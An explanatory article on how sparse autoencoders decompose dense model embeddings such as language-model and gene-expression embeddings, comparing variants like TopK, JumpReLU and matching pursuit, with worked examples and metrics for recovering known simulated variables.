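# Sparse autoencoders on dense embeddings, and whether they recover known generative variables

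## What are dense embeddings and generative variables, and why are they hard to match up?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a vector of numbers as a much longer vector in which only a few entries are active at a time. Researchers apply it to the internal vectors of larger models, such as language models and models of gene activity, because every entry in those vectors mixes several things together, which makes them hard to read. They hope that each entry of the longer vector will stand for one thing, such as the language of a sentence or the activity of one biological process. For most models, nobody has a list of the correct quantities to check the entries against. Simulated data comes with such a list, because whoever wrote the simulation knows exactly which quantities produced each data point.

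### Embeddings and the variables behind the data

An embedding is the vector of numbers a trained model uses to represent an input, and it is dense when most of its entries are non-zero. A language model turns the word "king" into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training sets these numbers to whatever values help with the model's task, and nobody assigns a meaning to any one of them. Meaning shows up in the relations between embeddings. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) starts from a regularity that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013, that subtracting the embedding of "queen" from that of "king" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "man". One vector seems to capture the difference between male and female in both pairs. Such regularities don't always hold. GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings,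 reportedly answered 75% of one set of analogy questions correctly and fewer than 30% of a larger one.

Biologists use embeddings for much the same reason, to compress something unwieldy. A gene expression measurement records how much RNA each gene in a single cell is producing. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2024) uses human bone marrow data covering 13,431 genes in 69,249 cells. A model called multiDGD combines the RNA measurements with data on how accessible each cell's DNA is, and represents each cell with 20 numbers. A biologist would like to know how those 20 numbers encode a cell's progress towards becoming a red blood cell, but there is no reason to expect any single number to represent it.

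A generative variable is a quantity that went into producing the data. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) gives the standard notation, in which a data point is g(z), where z lists the values of the underlying concepts and g is the process that turns them into an image or a text. For a drawing of three red circles, z might hold the number, the colour and the shape. Schuster's simulation generates artificial cells in the same way. For each cell, the program draws activity levels for 100 hidden regulators, shifts them to imitate technical noise, switches some of them off according to the cell's type, and adds up the rest into counts for 20,000 genes. Each of the 100 levels is a generative variable, and the program records its exact value. Real cells presumably have such regulators too, but nobody knows their values.

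The two are hard to match because the model receives only g(z), not z itself, and nothing in its training requires it to represent each entry of z separately.

### Variables as directions

Most attempts at matching rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a variable as a direction in the space of its embeddings. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, split the idea into two claims: that one can describe an embedding in terms of separately understandable features, and that each feature has its own direction. In symbols, an embedding h with n features is

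h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ says how strongly the feature is present in this particular input. The strengths may depend on the input in complicated ways. Only the last step, from strengths to embedding, has to be linear. There is a practical reason to expect this layout: neural networks consist mostly of multiplications and additions, so a later layer can pick up a variable that lies along one direction in a single step.

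Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. Counterexamples provide fairly strong evidence against the strong version. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie around a circle, and in several other language models, the numbers used in addition lie on a spiral. The weak version still stands, partly because it is so hard to refute.

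Lee and colleagues recount a study in which Neel Nanda and colleagues tested whether linear classifiers could read the board from the internal vectors of a network trained on records of Othello games. The classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at telling white stones from black, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's stones from the opponent's. The vectors encoded the board, but in different terms from the ones the researchers first chose. The variables in a simulation are likewise one of several possible ways to describe the same information, and a model may encode it in another.

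A successful classifier also does not prove that a concept has a consistent direction, which is needed to change the concept by adding a vector. *Do vision models know that three is three?* points out that a flat boundary can separate a concept's values even when there is no such direction.

### Why one coordinate responds to several things

Even if the hypothesis holds and every variable has its own direction, a single coordinate of the embedding can still be unreadable. The simplest cause is rotation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features at right angles to each other, both rotated 45 degrees from the axes. Each coordinate then responds to both features, although no information is lost. Researchers call a coordinate or neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, and monosemantic if it responds to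 only one. In many embeddings, nothing makes features line up with the axes. Elhage and colleagues note that multiplying all of a model's word embeddings by a random invertible matrix, then undoing the multiplication in the next set of weights, would give a model that behaves identically but has entirely different coordinates.

Rotating the axes back undoes that kind of mixing. It does not undo superposition, in which an embedding stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) explains why with a pigeonhole argument. If there are more features than neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron. The paper's example is three colours in a two-dimensional space, which is enough to illustrate most of what follows.

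Three features can be represented in a plane by three arrows of length 1 from the centre, at 120 degrees to one another: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, 0.87) and w₃ = (−½, −0.87). If the features have values f₁, f₂ and f₃, the first coordinate of the embedding is f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃, a mixture of all three. No rotation gives every feature its own axis, because the plane has only two axes. Each feature can still be read back by projecting the embedding onto its arrow and replacing negative results with zero, an operation known as a ReLU.

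| Features present, each at strength 1 | Embedding | Projections onto w₁, w₂, w₃ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first only | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| the first and the second | (½, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the readout is exact. With two, it identifies the right features but halves their strength. With all three, the arrows cancel and the embedding is the same as for an input with no features. Shi and colleagues observe that no method can then tell the two inputs apart. Superposition therefore works only to the extent that features rarely occur together.

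For n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the squared overlaps of all ordered pairs add up to at least n(n − d)/d. The triangle has six ordered pairs, each with an overlap of −½, so its squared overlaps add up to 1.5, the minimum for three directions in a plane. But the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the dimension, so an embedding with a thousand entries has room for far more than a thousand features, each interfering only slightly with the others.

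Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can produce such arrangements. They generated artificial features, each zero with a set probability and otherwise between 0 and 1, and trained a small network with a final ReLU to compress them into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them. They gave the network two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were always present, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, such networks never stored more features than they had dimensions.

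It is less certain how far this carries over to large models. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what one should generalise from their toy networks. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) now write in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* that there is ample evidence for superposition in neural networks. That evidence has to be indirect, because nobody can count a real model's features beforehand. Unreadable neurons do not prove superposition either. An Alignment Forum note, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, lists three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, including the rotated features described above and features that do not lie along directions.

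### What the older methods can separate

Principal component analysis (PCA), a method for separating mixtures that is much older than sparse autoencoders, finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. PCA doesn't use any information about the variables that produced the data. If the three features of the triangle vary independently and by equal amounts, the embeddings have the same variance in every direction of the plane, and PCA returns two arbitrary axes. Correlation between features causes a different problem. For two features a and b that tend to occur together, Elhage and colleagues give the first component as (a + b)/√2 and the second as (a − b)/√2, neither of which is a feature.

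Independent component analysis (ICA) is better suited to the task. It searches for directions along which the outputs are statistically independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. It can undo the 45-degree rotation if the two features are independent and do not both follow a bell curve. But standard ICA returns no more components than the data have dimensions, so for the triangle it gives two outputs for three features. Each output also mixes at least two features, because a linear readout in the plane can be at right angles to at most one of the three arrows.

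Sparse coding lifts the limit by assuming that only a few variables are active at once. Olshausen and Field proposed it in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to natural images. They were especially interested in overcomplete codes, which have more elements than the input has effective dimensions, so the elements necessarily overlap. In *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, Lewicki and Sejnowski derived a way to learn an overcomplete set of directions by treating it as a probabilistic model of the data.

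In the triangle example, the embedding (1, 0) may come from the first feature alone at strength 1. It may equally come from strengths of 2, 1 and 1, or of 3, 2 and 2, since adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the embedding unchanged. We can't tell from the embedding alone which explanation is right. If we assume that the fewest possible features are active, we choose the first feature alone. If the true strengths were 2, 1 and 1, that answer would be wrong, and we could not discover the mistake from the data.

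The gain is considerable in larger spaces. If up to k features can be active together, a single linear readout that works for every such combination needs a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square of k, according to results collected by Shi and colleagues. Sparse methods can work with a number that grows in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. These guarantees assume that the directions are known, but anyone studying a trained model also has to learn them from the embeddings. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn the directions and recover the active features at the same time, using a trained network in place of the separate search that classical sparse coding runs for each input.

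### Two questions behind "recovery"

A sparse autoencoder can recover a generative variable only if the model's embedding contains the variable and the autoencoder isolates it in one of its latents, the hidden units whose activations make up the long vector. Schuster tests these two conditions separately. A linear regression predicts each variable from the embedding, and its R², the share of the variable's variance that the regression explains, indicates how much of the variable the embedding contains. The correlation between the variable and each latent indicates whether any single latent isolates it.

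Keeping the questions separate helps in judging the autoencoder fairly, because it works only from the embedding and cannot recover information the model left out. In some cases, that information was also missing from the model's input. In Schuster's simulation, each cell type switches off about 70 of the 100 regulators on average. A regulator's level before it is switched off leaves no trace in that cell's gene counts, so no analysis of an embedding of those counts could recover it.

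A high R² does not show whether the features are isolated. In the code rotated by 45 degrees, regression recovers both features perfectly, even though neither coordinate corresponds to either feature. An autoencoder might return the same mixtures that the coordinates already hold.

If a linear regression predicts a variable with an R² of 0.5, the variable may be half lost, or it may be almost wholly present in superposition. Shi and colleagues work through a case in which two independent on-off features share a single dimension, pointing in opposite directions. The best linear prediction explains half the variance of each, however rare they are, while a readout with a ReLU approaches perfect prediction as they become rarer. For the triangle, with independent features of equal variance, the best linear prediction explains two-thirds. A sparse autoencoder's encoder typically includes a ReLU,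 so it could recover a variable in superposition better than the regression does.

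## How does a sparse autoencoder turn an embedding into sparse features?

A sparse autoencoder computes all its activations at once, with one matrix multiplication and a simple non-linear step. A second multiplication turns the activations back into an embedding. Training adjusts both matrices to shrink the difference between the rebuilt embedding and the original while keeping few latents active. Training doesn't use the true variables, so if a latent matches one of them, it is only because the match helped rebuild embeddings sparsely.

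### One forward pass

Take an embedding x with d entries and an autoencoder with m latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe a baseline design that comes down to two equations:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder (the first equation) turns the embedding into the activations z, and the decoder (the second equation) turns z into the reconstruction x̂.

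The autoencoder first subtracts b from the embedding, where b is a vector with d entries that represents the centre of the embeddings. Gao and colleagues start b at the geometric median of a sample, the point with the smallest total distance to the sampled embeddings, and then adjust it during training. Without this subtraction, some latents would have to be active on every input just to reproduce the average.

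The encoder matrix E has one row per latent. Each row is a direction, and multiplying the centred embedding by E measures how far the embedding extends along each direction. Adding the encoder bias c, which has one number per latent, gives the pre-activations. The ReLU then replaces negative pre-activations with zero, so a latent with a negative bias stays at zero until the embedding matches its row strongly enough.

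The decoder matrix D has one column per latent, and these columns make up the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each column by its latent's activation, adds up the results and puts the centre back:

x̂ = b + z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + zₘDₘ

Apart from b, this is the equation of the linear representation hypothesis with learned quantities in place of the true ones. If the autoencoder succeeds, the columns match the feature directions and the activations match the feature strengths, up to order and scale.

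A latent's row in the encoder can differ from its column in the decoder, and sometimes it should. Suppose an embedding contains two features with directions (1, 0) and (½, 0.87), which are 60 degrees apart. A latent for the first feature needs the decoder direction (1, 0), because that is what the feature adds to the embedding. But the encoder direction (1, −0.58) detects the first feature better than (1, 0) does, because it is perpendicular to the second feature and so doesn't respond to it.

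The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the dimension of the embedding. Schuster used 10,000 latents for multiDGD's 20-dimensional embeddings of bone marrow cells, an expansion factor of 500. An autoencoder of that size has 200,000 weights in each matrix and 10,020 numbers in the two bias vectors.

### What training minimises

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give a general loss that covers most designs:

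L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z) + αL_aux

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty S, weighted by λ, that grows as the activations become less sparse. The third is an optional term, weighted by α, for latents that have stopped activating.

If trained on squared error alone, an autoencoder with 2d latents could use one latent for the positive side of each of the d coordinates and another for the negative side. It would rebuild every embedding exactly, but its latents would be the same unreadable coordinates it was supposed to replace. Some pressure towards sparsity is needed to rule out this solution, in which about half the latents would be active on any input.

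A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct embeddings accurately without finding any structure in the data. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every possible embedding perfectly by giving each one its own latent and activating only that latent.

### An example by hand

The triangle of three features in a plane is small enough to work through in full. Suppose training has found the right dictionary, so the decoder's columns are w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2) and w₃ = (−½, −√3/2). Let the encoder's rows be the same three vectors, and set both biases to zero.

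| Input | Pre-activations | Activations | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2w₁ = (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| w₁ + w₂ = (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 |

The autoencoder reconstructs the first input exactly. It reconstructs the second at half size because the ReLU readout again halves the strengths. This halving happens because the directions overlap, so each feature adds 1 to its own latent and subtracts ½ from the other's.

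Multiplying the encoder by a constant, or gain, g cannot correct both inputs. The first input then gives an activation of 2g, which is correct only if g = 1. The second gives two activations of g/2, which are correct only if g = 2. With a gain of 2, the input (2, 0) would be reconstructed as (4, 0), so training settles on a compromise. If the two inputs are equally common, their errors add up to 4(1 − g)² + (1 − g/2)². This is smallest at g = 18/17, or about 1.06, which still reconstructs the second input at little more than half its size.

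Adding an encoder bias can also correct the codes for both inputs, but it produces wrong codes for others. With a gain of ⅔ and a bias of ⅔ for every latent, the first input gives 2, 0, 0 and the second gives 1, 1, 0, as they should. But when the first feature is present alone at strength 1, the activations are 4/3, ⅓ and ⅓, so two of the three active latents stand for features that are absent. The embedding is still reconstructed exactly, because the extra ⅓ on every latent cancels out. An embedding of zeros is also reconstructed exactly, even though it activates all three latents at ⅔. These wrong codes have the same squared error as the right ones, but a sparsity penalty would be higher for the wrong ones. For the single feature, the activations add up to 2 instead of 1.

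### From the L1 penalty to TopK and its successors

The first sparse autoencoders for this purpose combined a ReLU with a penalty on the sum of the activations. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge found that this simple method could identify known features in toy data, in Conjecture's 2022 interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues also applied them to language models, using the same weights for the encoder and decoder, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Gao and colleagues then replaced the penalty with TopK, a rule that Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had proposed in 2013, and trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

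The main variants differ in how they get from the pre-activations a to the activations z, and in whether they need a penalty.

| Variant | Activation of latent i | Sparsity term | What sets L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | aᵢ if positive, otherwise 0 | λ(z₁ + … + zₘ) | λ, indirectly |
| TopK | aᵢ if among the k largest for this input, otherwise 0 | none | k, for each input |
| BatchTopK | aᵢ if among the n × k largest in a batch of n inputs, otherwise 0 | none | k, on average |
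| JumpReLU | aᵢ if above a learned threshold θᵢ, otherwise 0 | λ × number of active latents | λ, indirectly |
| Matryoshka | any of the rules above | the rule's own term, if any, for each nested dictionary | as for the rule it uses |
| Matching pursuit | found step by step from what is still unexplained | none | number of steps, as an upper limit |

One way to encourage sparse features is to use a ReLU activation with an L1 penalty. Penalizing L0, the average number of active latents per input, would be more direct, but this count doesn't change when an activation changes slightly, so it gives gradient descent no useful gradient. The L1 norm does change, because it is the sum of the activations, which ReLU keeps from being negative. The L1 penalty also reduces the activations of latents that should be active, an effect known as shrinkage.

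The L1 penalty can also be lowered without making the activations sparser. Halving every activation and doubling every decoder column halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each column at 1. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a later alternative, which multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its column, so that rescaling no longer lowers the penalty.

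**TopK** keeps the k largest pre-activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. The loss needs no sparsity term, so training only minimizes reconstruction error. In the triangle example with k = 2, the input (2, 0) has pre-activations 2, −1 and −1, so one of the two values kept is negative. Gao and colleagues add a ReLU to set such values to zero, although they found that the k largest were almost always positive for reasonable choices of k.

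Gao and colleagues also found that removing the encoder bias c made no difference to the final reconstruction error. Without c, a TopK autoencoder in effect applies a different threshold to each input, set at the level where exactly k latents pass. A simple input therefore gets as many latents as a complicated one. They considered this probably suboptimal and would have preferred to constrain only the average number of latents per input.

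**BatchTopK.** *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) made that change by pooling the pre-activations of all n inputs in a batch and keeping the n × k largest. If the two inputs of the triangle example form a batch and k is 1.5, the rule keeps three activations, one for the first input and two for the second, which is the correct number for each. On GPT-2 small, the rule activated a single latent for some inputs and more than 80 for others. The inputs with very few active latents were mostly the marker that opens each text, which carries little information.

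*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies an autoencoder to a model that designs molecules. It uses k = 64 and batches of 512, so the rule keeps 32,768 activations per batch, but the number kept for each molecule varies.

The rule makes an input's activations depend on the other inputs in its batch. To remove this dependence, Bussmann and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold after training. They set it to the average of the smallest positive activation in each of several batches. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses exact selection during training and a threshold afterwards.

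A **JumpReLU** autoencoder learns a threshold for each latent during training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use this to address a weakness of the ReLU. For example, a latent's pre-activation might be 2 when its feature is present and 0.2 when the feature is absent, because other features overlap with it. A ReLU outputs the 0.2. Lowering the bias by 0.3 removes the 0.2 but also reduces the 2 to 1.7. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 returns 0 when the feature is absent and the full 2 when it is present.

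JumpReLU penalizes the number of active latents directly, which brings back the problem of the missing gradient. A small change to a threshold has no effect on a given input unless its pre-activation is right at the threshold. Averaged over many inputs, though, the loss changes smoothly. Raising the threshold switches the latent off for the few inputs just above it. For each of these inputs, the penalty falls by λ and the reconstruction error rises somewhat. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the net effect from the inputs whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around the threshold, and use it as a substitute gradient. The penalty trains only the thresholds, while all other parameters learn from the reconstruction error, much as in TopK.

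With L1 and JumpReLU, researchers choose λ and must train the autoencoder to find out what L0 it produces. The right λ for one model is a poor guide to the right λ for another. To get JumpReLU autoencoders near an L0 of 16, 32 and 64, Bussmann and colleagues used penalties of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Google's Gemma 2 2B. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid this trial and error with a controller that adjusts λ during training until L0 reaches a target. BatchTopK lets researchers set L0 directly, even to a fraction. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) train one autoencoder with an L0 of 1.8. Controlling L0 directly makes experiments easier to compare, but it doesn't determine which L0 is correct.

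### Nested dictionaries

A sparsity penalty can also make the autoencoder learn the wrong features. Suppose every comma in a text carries two features, "punctuation" and "comma", whose directions are at right angles and which each have strength 1. Two latents, one for each feature, rebuild the embedding with activations that add up to 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions rebuilds it just as well with an activation of √2, about 1.41. The L1 penalty therefore favours the single latent, and the punctuation latent then stays off for commas. This is called feature absorption, where a latent for a general feature stays off on some inputs because more specific latents represent that feature there.

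Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, address this by changing the loss. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose a series of increasing lengths m₁ < m₂ < … < m, either once before training or afresh for each batch. The first m₁ latents must reconstruct the embedding on their own, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. In the general form that *SynthSAEBench* gives, the loss is

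L = Σᵢ (‖x − x̂ᵢ‖² + λSᵢ) + αL_aux

where x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the first mᵢ latents and Sᵢ is their sparsity penalty.

If the smallest dictionary in the comma example contains only the punctuation latent, its squared error is 1 when that latent is on and 2 when it is off. Adding the L1 penalties for both dictionaries gives a total loss of 1 + 3λ for the correct solution and 2 + 1.41λ for the absorbed one, so the correct solution has the lower loss when λ is below about 0.63. The penalty still favours absorption, but absorption now increases the smallest dictionary's error.

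The order also changes what the latents specialise in. Early latents take part in every reconstruction, so they tend to represent features that help with many inputs, while later ones can be narrower. This suits data with a hierarchy of general and specific features. If the true variables have no such hierarchy, there is less reason to expect the nesting to help.

### Choosing latents one after another

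All the designs so far compute their activations in a single pass, which is why the triangle's pairs come back at half size. Matching pursuit, a sparse coding algorithm from 1993, selects latents one at a time, accounting for what the earlier ones already explain. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) turned it into an autoencoder with no separate encoder matrix, which roughly halves the number of parameters.

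The algorithm starts with the centred embedding as its residual, the part it has yet to reconstruct. It takes the dot product of the residual with every decoder direction and picks the latent with the largest result, which becomes that latent's activation. It then subtracts the activation times the latent's direction from the residual and repeats these steps on what is left. If it picks the same latent again, it adds the new activation to the earlier one.

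The table below shows the steps for the input w₁ + w₂, which the single-pass encoder rebuilt at half size. The first two latents tie at the start, and we pick the first.

| Step | Latent chosen | Amount added | Activations so far | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | second | 0.75 | 0.5, 0.75, 0 | 0.19 |
| 3 | first | 0.375 | 0.875, 0.75, 0 | 0.05 |
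| 4 | second | 0.19 | 0.875, 0.94, 0 | 0.01 |

After two steps, the error is below the single pass's 0.25, and with further steps the activations approach the correct values of 1, 1 and 0. The input 2w₁ needs only one step because no residual remains after it. The same calculation therefore handles both cases, which no single gain could do.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a longer treatment of the method, explains why the algorithm can choose the same latent more than once. Each subtraction leaves a residual at right angles to the latent just chosen, but not necessarily to the earlier ones. T steps can therefore activate fewer than T latents, as in the table, where four steps activate two. Orthogonal matching pursuit, an older refinement, prevents this by keeping the residual at right angles to every latent chosen so far.

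The reconstruction error never rises from one step to the next, so researchers can add steps after training. But Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstruction gets substantially worse when k rises well above its training value, unless they train with several values of k at once.

The example makes matching pursuit look better than it is, because it takes the correct directions as given. A sparse autoencoder has to learn those directions during training, and matching pursuit's greater ability to reduce the error does not always help it do so. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that matching pursuit can use the overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction without learning the features themselves.

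### Dead latents

A latent that never activates contributes nothing to the reconstruction, and ordinary training has almost no way to repair it. If the ReLU outputs zero on every input, a small change to the latent's encoder row still gives zero, and a change to its decoder column has no effect because the column is multiplied by zero. The squared error therefore provides no gradient for either. The same happens in a TopK autoencoder to a latent that is never among the top k.

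In tests on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of an autoencoder's 2 million latents went dead without countermeasures. They also cite an autoencoder by Adly Templeton and colleagues in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were still alive. These counts depend on how long a latent must be inactive before researchers call it dead. Gao and colleagues set the threshold at 10 million tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model processes), while *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses 100 training steps for GPT-2 and 1,000 for Mistral.

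The older remedy is resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new starting weights. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* does this every ten passes through the data, starting with the twentieth, and replaces at most 2% of the latents each time. Resampling can work well. Gao and colleagues report that their baseline autoencoders, many of which used it, had no more dead latents than their TopK ones.

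For TopK, Gao and colleagues introduced an auxiliary loss. It takes the error of the normal reconstruction, e = x − x̂, and has the dead latents reconstruct that error:

L_aux = ‖e − ê‖²

Here ê is the sum of the decoder directions of the 512 dead latents with the largest pre-activations, each multiplied by its activation. The term usually has a weight α of 1/32 in the total loss and adds about 10% to the computation needed for training. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which adapts the loss to autoencoders that span several layers of a model, explains that the loss helps because reconstructing the error gives dead latents the gradient they were missing.

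Suppose the first two latents in the triangle example work and the third is dead. An input with only the third feature has negative pre-activations for both working latents, so the reconstruction is zero and the error is w₃. The dead latent can reduce the auxiliary loss on this input by turning towards w₃, the direction missing from the dictionary. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* treats the error as a fixed target, so the auxiliary loss doesn't train the working latents to leave errors that dead latents can easily reconstruct.

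Gao and colleagues' other remedy for dead latents is tied initialisation. They draw the decoder directions at random and start each encoder row parallel to the matching decoder column, so each latent starts out responding to the same direction it adds to the reconstruction. If the starting directions were unrelated, an active latent would mostly add error, and training would tend to push its activation down, which may be why so many latents never recover. Unlike Cunningham and colleagues, they tie the directions only at the start, so the encoder can still learn directions that avoid overlapping features. With both tied initialisation and the auxiliary loss, only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead.

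The auxiliary loss can keep latents alive without making them match real features, because any direction that reduces the remaining error lowers the loss. Dead latents are also not always a problem. In Schuster's bone marrow autoencoder, 5,318 of the 10,000 latents stayed alive, or about 266 for each of the embedding's 20 dimensions. Schuster chose a large dictionary, preferring redundant latents to the risk of missing something.

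## How is the recovery of a known variable measured?

The simplest check compares the latents' activations with the true values recorded in a simulation. If the simulation also fixes the direction of each feature in the embedding, researchers can compare those directions with the columns of the decoder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark allows both comparisons. In Schuster's simulation, a trained model produces the embeddings and nobody chooses the directions, so researchers mainly compare values. An autoencoder can do well on one common measure and badly on another because the measures use different criteria for success.

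### How much information survives

Explained variance is the share of the embedding's variance that the reconstruction reproduces:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / Var(x)

Here E‖x − x̂‖² is the average squared error and Var(x) is the total variance of the embedding. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average embedding scores 0. The true variables don't appear in the formula, so any dictionary that rebuilds embeddings well gets a high score. Among five designs in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark results, matching pursuit explains the most variance, but its latents are the worst detectors of the true features.

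A good dictionary can also score badly on explained variance. If an autoencoder finds every feature but an L1 penalty shrinks all the activations to half their proper size, the explained variance is at most 0.75, even though every latent is still exactly proportional to its feature.

The R² of a linear regression from the embedding to a variable does not depend on the autoencoder, but it helps interpret the autoencoder's other scores. If the R² is 1, a correlation of 0.6 between a latent and the variable is poor. If the R² is 0.4, the best linear readout correlates with the variable at only 0.63, so a correlation of 0.6 is about as high as one could expect.

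Researchers can also regress each variable on all the latents together. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested this and other measures on artificial codes. They built each code from the true variables by a known rule instead of training a network, so any misleading score came from the measure itself. R² stayed reliable when the variables were correlated and when the code had more entries than there were variables. But, as with the two features rotated by 45 degrees, a perfect R² doesn't show that each variable has its own latent.

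### Comparing activations with true values

For each variable, Schuster reports the highest Pearson correlation with any latent's activation. The correlation is 1 if the activation rises linearly with the variable, whatever its scale.

Checking only the latent that correlates best with a variable can miss a variable that is split between two latents. A ReLU latent can't be negative, so it can copy at most one side of a variable that takes both signs. If the variable follows a bell curve around zero, a latent that exactly copies its positive half has a correlation of 0.86 with it. A second latent could copy the negative half, and the difference between the two would then equal the variable exactly. But neither latent would reach 0.95, the correlation at which Schuster counts a latent as corresponding to a variable.

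Curved relationships also lower the correlation. A latent equal to the cube of the same variable correlates with it at 0.77. One version of the score that Joshi and colleagues examine replaces the values with their ranks, so any relationship that always rises scores 1.

Correlated variables cause the opposite problem, because a latent that mixes them can look as if it tracks only one. For example, suppose two variables a and b have equal variance, and two latents have activations 2a + b and a + 2b. If a and b are independent, each latent correlates with its main variable at 0.89. If a and b correlate at 0.9, each latent's correlation with its main variable rises to 0.99, although the mixtures are the same. In Joshi and colleagues' tests, this effect gave mixed codes average correlations as high as 0.97.

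In a simulation, researchers can fix this by generating new data in which the variables are independent. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) picks the best latent for each concept on one dataset, then measures its correlation on a second, where the concepts have no built-in correlations. On such data, the correlation of the latent 2a + b with a would drop back to 0.89. Using separate data also removes the advantage of latents that did well by luck on the first dataset.

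If a feature is absent from most inputs, a latent can be treated as a detector that fires when its activation is above zero. Precision (P) is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is present, and recall (R) is the share of the feature's occurrences in which the latent fires. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each latent with the feature closest to its decoder direction and average the scores over all latents.

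F1 and correlation can differ sharply. Suppose a feature is present at strength 1 in 100 of 10,000 inputs, and its latent has an activation of 1 on all 100 and 0.1 on 198 others. Recall is 1, precision is 100/298, or 0.34, and F1 is 0.50. The correlation is 0.99 because the false activations are so weak. Raising the firing threshold to 0.5 would make the latent a perfect detector. F1 also requires a clear difference between present and absent. Many of Schuster's simulated regulators are counts that almost never reach zero before the cell type switches some of them off, so "present" would need an arbitrary cut-off.

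Schuster measures redundancy by counting how many latents correlate with a variable at 0.95 or more, and how many latents correlate that strongly with another latent. Ideally, each variable would have one latent. These counts detect duplicate latents but can miss a variable that is split across several latents. For example, if two latents each respond to a different half of the occurrences of a rare on-off feature, each correlates with the feature at about 0.71. The count for that feature is therefore zero, even though the two latents together detect every occurrence.

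### Comparing directions

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A common test computes the absolute cosine similarity between a feature's true direction and each decoder column, and counts the feature as recovered if the highest value passes a threshold such as 0.9. The same latent can count as a match for several features. The test also does not measure when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder.

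The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, rules out double counting by pairing each feature with a different latent. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted it from research on independent component analysis. For true directions wᵢ and decoder columns Dⱼ, it is

MCC = (1/n) Σ |cos(wᵢ, Dⱼ)|

where the sum runs over the paired features and latents, and n is the number of features or the number of latents, whichever is smaller. A procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total. Joshi and colleagues use the same name for a version that pairs latents with variables by the correlation of their values. The two versions can give one autoencoder different scores. Correlated variables inflate the second directly, for example, but don't enter the formula for the first.

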